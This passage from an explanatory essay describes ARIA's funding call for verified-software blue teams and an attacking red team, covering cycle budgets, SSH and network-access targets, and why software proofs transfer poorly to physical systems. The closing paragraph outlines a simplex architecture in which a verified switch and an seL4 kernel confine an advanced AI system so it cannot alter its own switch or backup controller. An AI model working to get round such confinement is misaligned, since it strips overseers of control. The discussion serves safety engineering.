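ARIA's call offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams" that would build and verify software and one "red team" that would attack it. Each blue team would typically have two to four people and receive about £2.5 to £3.5 million, while the red team would receive £2 to £3 million. No organisation could take both roles.

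Work proceeds in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component while the red team watches. The red team then attacks it for a week and writes a report. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees on its next target with ARIA. Targets can become more ambitious as AI improves. About seven cycles fit between September 2026 and the end of November 2027. ARIA expects a team to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average cycle, or about £1.4 million in total, so computing could take up around half of a project's budget.

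One suggested target is SSH, the standard way to log in to a server remotely. In this example, the attacker has no account but can send the server any data. A team would at least have to verify the code that reads incoming messages, encrypts the connection and decides whom to let in. The most ambitious version is a complete verified server that could replace existing ones. At the waterworks, such a server could remove one route to the pump's computer.

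Another target is the software that decides which devices may connect to a private network. Its specification requires that only authorised devices can find and reach the systems that the rules allow. But ARIA lets the team assume the device identities are genuine. If a criminal persuades an employee to register a laptop, the verified software will let the laptop in and still meet its specification.

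The attack exercises should be most useful for finding assumptions like this one, but a single week is short. The attackers in HACMS had six weeks, and ARIA's red team would face three to five blue teams at once. The red team can prepare during the building phase and use AI to work faster, but a week without a successful attack would still be weak evidence that a system is secure.

ARIA requires the teams to publish all their specifications and proofs, though they can keep ownership of the software. Outsiders can then look for mistakes that the red team missed. ARIA will also judge teams on whether people are likely to install what they build, since a verified server has to be used to protect anyone.

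ARIA has since announced eight projects that share £22 million, which is more projects and more money than it originally planned. The first cycle was due to end in late October 2026, but by early December ARIA did not appear to have published a finished proof or an attack report from any project. The call for more blue teams was still open at that point. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and may make no awards in a given round. A team that started in March 2027 would have time for only four cycles.

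DeepMind's four weeks suggest that a team can do a lot in one cycle. But ARIA's teams are small, and Google hasn't revealed how much computing it used, so it is unclear whether £200,000 would pay for a project the size of Signal.

### What became of the earlier applications

ARIA originally wanted to verify controllers. The nine teams it chose in 2025 studied possible uses in fields such as energy, transport, health and logistics. In a power network, for example, an AI system controlled by a gatekeeper might decide when to charge batteries.

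None of these studies appears to have produced an end-to-end guarantee for a controller in use. They were only preparatory, and the gatekeeper they were meant to use was dropped along with the machine-learning area. The missing guarantees therefore don't show that the approach fails in physical systems, where nobody has yet tried it on the scale that ARIA planned.

### From programs to controllers

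If the cybersecurity projects succeed, they will support several parts of ARIA's plan by showing that AI can write very long proofs on a small team's budget, that people can review the specifications, and that the assumptions hold under a determined attack. All three also matter for a water tank. An AI system that can verify a server should have little trouble finding the certificate with V(x) = x⁴, or proving that the pump's computer runs the network with the same rounding as the proof.

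The lemma about the network is harder to prove. Skill at proving theorems about programs doesn't reduce the number of cases a verifier may have to examine in a large network. A programmer can also break a large program into small functions and verify them one at a time, but a trained network seldom divides into parts that can be verified separately.

World models differ even more. Chip makers design a processor to follow its written description and treat any departure as a fault. Rain isn't designed, so engineers have to fit the model to the weather, and when the two don't match, they can only change the model. Proofs about software also rarely depend on estimates of how often something happens, whereas the tank's 1.56% depends on a measured standard deviation.

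A red team would also be less useful for the tank. Attackers can send a server the worst input they can think of thousands of times a day, so a week of attacks could reveal a serious flaw in the pump's software. They can't create an extreme storm, and a week of normal weather would reveal very little about the chance of an extreme flood.

For these reasons, we would learn more about physical systems from a failure in software than from a success. If AI-written proofs can't secure a server, whose behaviour people can describe exactly, they are unlikely to secure a power grid. Securing the server would still leave the grid's main difficulties unsolved.

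Software proofs would contribute directly to physical safety in one arrangement, the simplex architecture. The switch that takes control from an advanced AI system is an ordinary program there, so a team could verify it with the methods used for Signal. A kernel such as seL4 could confine the AI system, as HACMS confined the helicopter's less critical software, so that the AI system could not alter the switch or the backup controller. The owner would still need a certificate for the backup controller, and somebody would still have to measure how much the water moves at the waterworks.
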